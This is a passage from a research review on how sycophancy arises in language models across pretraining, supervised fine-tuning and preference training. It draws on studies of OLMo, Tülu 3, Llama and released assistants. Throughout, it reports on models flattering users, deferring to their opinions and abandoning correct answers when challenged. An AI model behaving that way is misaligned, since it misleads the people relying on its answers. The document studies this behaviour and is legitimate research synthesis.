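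Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. Their percentages somewhat understate its effect, because changes late in training look small when scores are already high. On opinions, SFT raised Tülu 3's rate of siding with the user from 72.1% to 84.8%, and DPO raised it to 92.0%. Each step roughly doubled the odds, and the formula for penalized training uses odds.

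Averaging also hides some large changes. On Reddit posts where the community had blamed the writer, DPO made OLMo 3 validate the writer 14 points more often and give indirect advice 18 points more often, but accept the writer's framing 17 points less often. Tülu 3's indirectness on these posts rose by 16 points. The ELEPHANT averages in the table leave out indirectness and framing on these posts.

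A more serious limitation is that people did not choose the preferred answers in these three pipelines, as far as the published recipes show. According to Blank and colleagues, a GPT model judged all of Tülu 3's comparisons, and SmolLM3's developers drew on the same collection. In nearly half of OLMo 3's comparisons, the developers simply labelled a large model's answer as better than a small model's. The results therefore show that preference training adds little sycophancy on average in these open recipes, but they do not test the effect of human evaluators. In public data, however, people's overall preference for inappropriate agreement was weak.

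Neither account explains the 11.7-point rise in OLMo 3's opinion score during the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This stage normally uses tasks that a program can check, so an evaluator's preference for agreement should not matter. Yang and colleagues do not identify a cause.

### The trouble with testing base models

The base scores are the least reliable, because a base model has not learned to hold a conversation. Fewer than half of the base models' ELEPHANT answers were coherent, and the table includes only those. When Yang and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict on the Reddit posts, the OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 base models each gave nearly the same verdict on every post. OLMo 3's base model absolved the writer 99.7% of the time, and SmolLM3's 0.2% of the time.

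SycEval counts correct answers that turn wrong after a rebuttal, but a base model may change its answer after any message. Huang and Cai (2026) controlled for this in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They wrote the assistant's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then had the user reply with either an opposing opinion or a neutral remark. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B dropped the verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark. The fall in SycEval scores from the base models to the SFT models may therefore only mean that the models learned to follow a conversation.

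In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied directions in OLMo 3's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. These directions formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished assistant. But a model has to represent flattery to predict internet text, so finding a sycophancy direction in a base model does not show that the model behaves sycophantically.

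### Separating influence from firmness

Even for a model that converses normally, a flip rate mixes two quantities. Whether a claim changes an answer depends on how much the claim moves the model and on how firmly the model held the answer. Yao and colleagues separate these using the probabilities that a model gives to the options of a multiple-choice question:

gap = ln( P(own answer) / P(suggested answer) )

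push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. The following numbers are invented to show why this matters.

| | Base model | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct answer, no claim | 60% | 97% |
| Probability of suggested wrong answer, no claim | 20% | 1% |
| Gap without the claim | 1.1 | 4.6 |
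| Push from "I think the answer is B" | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Gap with the claim | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| Result | Flips | Keeps its answer |

The claim moved the assistant more, but only the base model flipped. Judged by flips, the assistant would seem less sycophantic.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages and found that firmness changes a great deal during training. Post-training widened the typical gap between a model's first and second choices by a factor of two to twenty, while accuracy on a broad knowledge test changed by only a few points. A firmer model is also harder to correct when it is wrong.

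Every base model showed deference, and base models ranked different sources and wordings in much the same order as the models trained from them. In ten such comparisons across four datasets, the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases. However, some of this apparent deference was a response to an option being mentioned at all, since mentioning it without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

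In base models, the user's opinion multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2.7, beyond the effect of merely mentioning the answer. The factor rose to between 7 and 55 in the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but stayed near the base level in Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3. So these models learn to defer to users in pretraining, and later training strengthens this tendency considerably in three of the five lineages.

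Capitulation followed a different pattern. After the model answered, the user wrote, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that Yao and colleagues could measure mostly kept their correct answers, and almost always kept those they held most firmly. Every later checkpoint gave up more answers than its base model at every level of firmness. The released models gave up the answers they held least firmly more than half the time.

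Models seem to start capitulating during SFT, although the direct evidence comes from one lineage. The Llama 3.1 base model seldom capitulated. Tülu 3, which was trained from it, capitulated most after SFT, and DPO then reduced the behaviour. In OLMo 2, capitulation rose through SFT, DPO and the final stage, but the effect of SFT is unknown because the base model stopped answering with a letter in the second round.

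Huang and Cai reach a different conclusion about base models. They followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages and found that deference and capitulation usually appeared before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion initially made the model drop its verdict 24 points more often than a neutral remark did. This difference reached 59 points within 2,000 steps of instruction-style data entering pretraining. In Apertus, the difference stayed small until SFT. Between the base model and the release, the effect typically rose or fell by 11 points.

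Part of the conflict comes from whether the user names an alternative answer, as an opposing opinion does and a bare objection does not. Yao and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1's base model switched about half of its answers when the user named one. But Huang and Cai often found capitulation before post-training even to bare challenges. Their models were defending verdicts that the researchers had written, and a base model may give those up more easily than its own answers. The claim that base models rarely capitulate is therefore safest for bare objections to the model's own factual answers.

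### Evidence that later training adds sycophancy

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, introduced SYCON-Bench and concluded that alignment tuning amplifies sycophancy. They assigned models a position in a debate and had the user object without giving a reason. Among models that defended the position in the first round, this is how often they still defended it in the second:

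| Model | Base | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% | 100% |

Only the two smallest models had large drops, and the result reverses for Qwen2.5 72B. Hong and colleagues did not test SFT checkpoints, so their comparison can't separate the effects of SFT and preference training.

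Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared base models with finished assistants on seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggested answer and a fabricated earlier reply. Four of five base models rarely followed the cues. In OLMo 2, the share of known answers that flipped rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, so the main change again came before preference training.

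Base models hold their answers loosely, so they should flip more easily under the same pressure. They did in Yao and colleagues' single-question tests, but Gupta and colleagues found the opposite, so how firmly models hold their answers can't explain both results. Only one of Gupta and colleagues' seven cues is a plain suggestion from the user, which may account for some of the difference, but neither team has tested this.

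The clearest case of preference training adding sycophancy still comes from Blank and colleagues, who found that OLMo 3 7B capitulated 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Yang and colleagues tested the same two checkpoints with SycEval and found a rise of only 3.3 percentage points. SycEval's rebuttals include a specific wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation, and the SFT checkpoint already gave in to them 60% of the time. Blank and colleagues' main test uses objections without an alternative answer, and the SFT checkpoint usually resisted those.

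Their further experiments show that the choice of models used to write the answers can cause the rise. In the part of the data with the largest effect, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model capitulated 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a capitulation rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of answer-writing models, the log of the ratio of the two models' capitulation rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

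The same method explains the difference between OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The official Tülu 3 became slightly less prone to capitulate during DPO, consistent with the results of Yao and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but had the two Qwen models write the answers, capitulation more than doubled.

This supports one part of the formal theory and undermines another. In OLMo 3 comparisons where exactly one answer endorsed a false premise, that answer was labelled as preferred only 10.6% of the time. A reward tilt estimated from those choices would be about −2.1, which would predict less sycophancy. But DPO also passes on habits of the answers' writers that don't appear in the answers themselves. The learned reward can therefore favour capitulation, as amplification requires, even if no evaluator preferred it.

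Removing the cause from the data is difficult. Blank and colleagues filtered out 60,000 of the comparisons that seemed most responsible, but this had little effect. A follow-up, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), reports a similar failure after removing 30,000 pairs with a different detector.

Preference training may also change which questions a model yields on under pressure, even if its average sycophancy stays the same. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions each released model yielded on most, after accounting for its answers without pressure. Base models barely improved these predictions. For Tülu 3 8B, the checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, compared with 19% for a different assistant built on the same base model.

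That is partly because a model that has just completed preference training is already close to the final model. The pattern still fits the finding by Shapira and colleagues that optimizing against a reward model raises agreement on some prompts and lowers it on others, since these opposite changes can leave the average flat.

### Feedback at one remove

Defenders of the training explanation can reply that SFT is no longer free of feedback. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a sizable portion of the SFT answers in their three pipelines came from frontier models, which had already gone through preference training. A new model could therefore learn to please evaluators by imitating an older model that learned to do so from ratings.

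One experiment shows that imitation can pass on some sycophancy. Blank and colleagues used only the preferred answers from OLMo 3's comparisons for SFT, without the rejected ones. Capitulation rose, but by less than half as much as under DPO. The preferred answers came mostly from capable assistants with training of their own, and the experiment does not show how those assistants became sycophantic.

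Models may also inherit sycophancy from their pretraining data. The exception among Gupta and colleagues' base models was Qwen2.5 7B, which followed misleading cues more often than the finished assistant did. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining text and to write some of it. The jump in OLMo 3 when instruction-style data was added also suggests this. But Apertus's pretraining data included instruction-style text too, and its capitulation stayed low until SFT. Inheritance from earlier assistants is also unlikely to explain Perez and colleagues' result, because the models they tested were built before ChatGPT's release.

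The evidence from the training datasets is ambiguous. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, then measured how strongly training examples activated it. SFT and preference data scored about the same on average, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each pipeline all came from SFT.

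The examples make this measure less convincing. Tülu 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of mathematics problems. A typical one is to calculate what Mr. Johnson will pay to take his three children to the pool, which contains no opinion for an answer to agree with. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring data tends to contain people's names and words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the measure may be detecting a cheerful tone.

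Tülu 3's lowest-scoring SFT dataset was OASST1, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. That fits the inheritance reply, but in the other two pipelines the lowest-scoring datasets were records of models using software tools. Yang and colleagues also scored a public set of human preferences and found that it activated the direction less than either kind of training data. This result doesn't rule out inheritance, because the comparison tests different human-written texts, not the models that wrote the SFT answers.

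None of these studies tests whether human feedback can make a model sycophantic through its fine-tuning data. A proper test would fine-tune copies of one base model on the same prompts, each with answers from a different source: people, a model before preference training, or the same model after it. If only the answers from the preference-trained model made the copies sycophantic, the feedback used to train that model would be affecting the copies through its answers.

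Even if the reply is right, the formula for penalized training would not predict how much sycophancy a model picks up from SFT, because SFT involves no reward tilt or β. The model learns to imitate the habits of whoever wrote its examples. The formula would apply to the older assistant, whose training records are usually private.

### How far the open models generalize

Most of the stage-by-stage evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained with DPO on answers that other models wrote. Companies train much larger assistants, often with reward models and many rounds of reinforcement learning. The closest evidence from a company's own RLHF is the record of Claude 2's training described earlier, in which two of three kinds of sycophancy increased.

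The effect of preference training on sycophancy may depend on model size. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked models about everyday choices between two defensible options, such as names for a cat. In one version, the user first said they had already chosen one. For OLMo 3.1 32B, this raised agreement by 19 points before DPO and by 42 points after it. The increase from 19 to 42 points is much larger than most of the changes at the preference stage in smaller models, but it comes from one model and a different test.

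### The range among released assistants

Released assistants differ widely in sycophancy, and the same assistant can do well on one test and badly on another. In Hong and colleagues' 2025 tests of 17 models, GPT-4o held its debate position for an average of 4.7 of five rounds but challenged a user's stereotype for only 1.2.

Parikh's survey is more recent and covers 106 models, collected up to early October 2026. It compares models' agreement when the question is neutral ("Is Willow the better choice?") and when it is leading ("Willow is the better choice, right?"). The table shows the effect of the leading version on one recent model from each of six families.

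| Model | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −39 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −28 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −9 points |
| Qwen 3.8 (2.4T) | −5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | −3 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +4 points |

Older models more often went along with the user; Qwen2.5 72B, for example, did so by 16 points. Both options are defensible, so these figures measure how models respond to a user's evident wish, not how often they endorse errors. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

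The newer models' resistance is also limited to certain phrasings. When the user said they had settled on an option and then asked whether it was better, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less when the user added "right?" but 48 points more when the user said they had settled on the choice. Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" also increased agreement in nearly every model.

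None of the open checkpoints that Parikh tested resisted "right?", which suggests that some companies use a training step missing from the open recipes. Differences between released assistants may therefore reflect efforts to reduce sycophancy as much as differences in the original feedback.

The effect also depends on the neutral question. Adding "right?" significantly lowered agreement in 35 models and raised it in 8, compared with asking "Is Willow the better choice?" When Parikh changed the neutral question to "Should I go with Willow?" and reworded the leading one to match, the leading question significantly lowered agreement in 81 models and significantly raised it in none.
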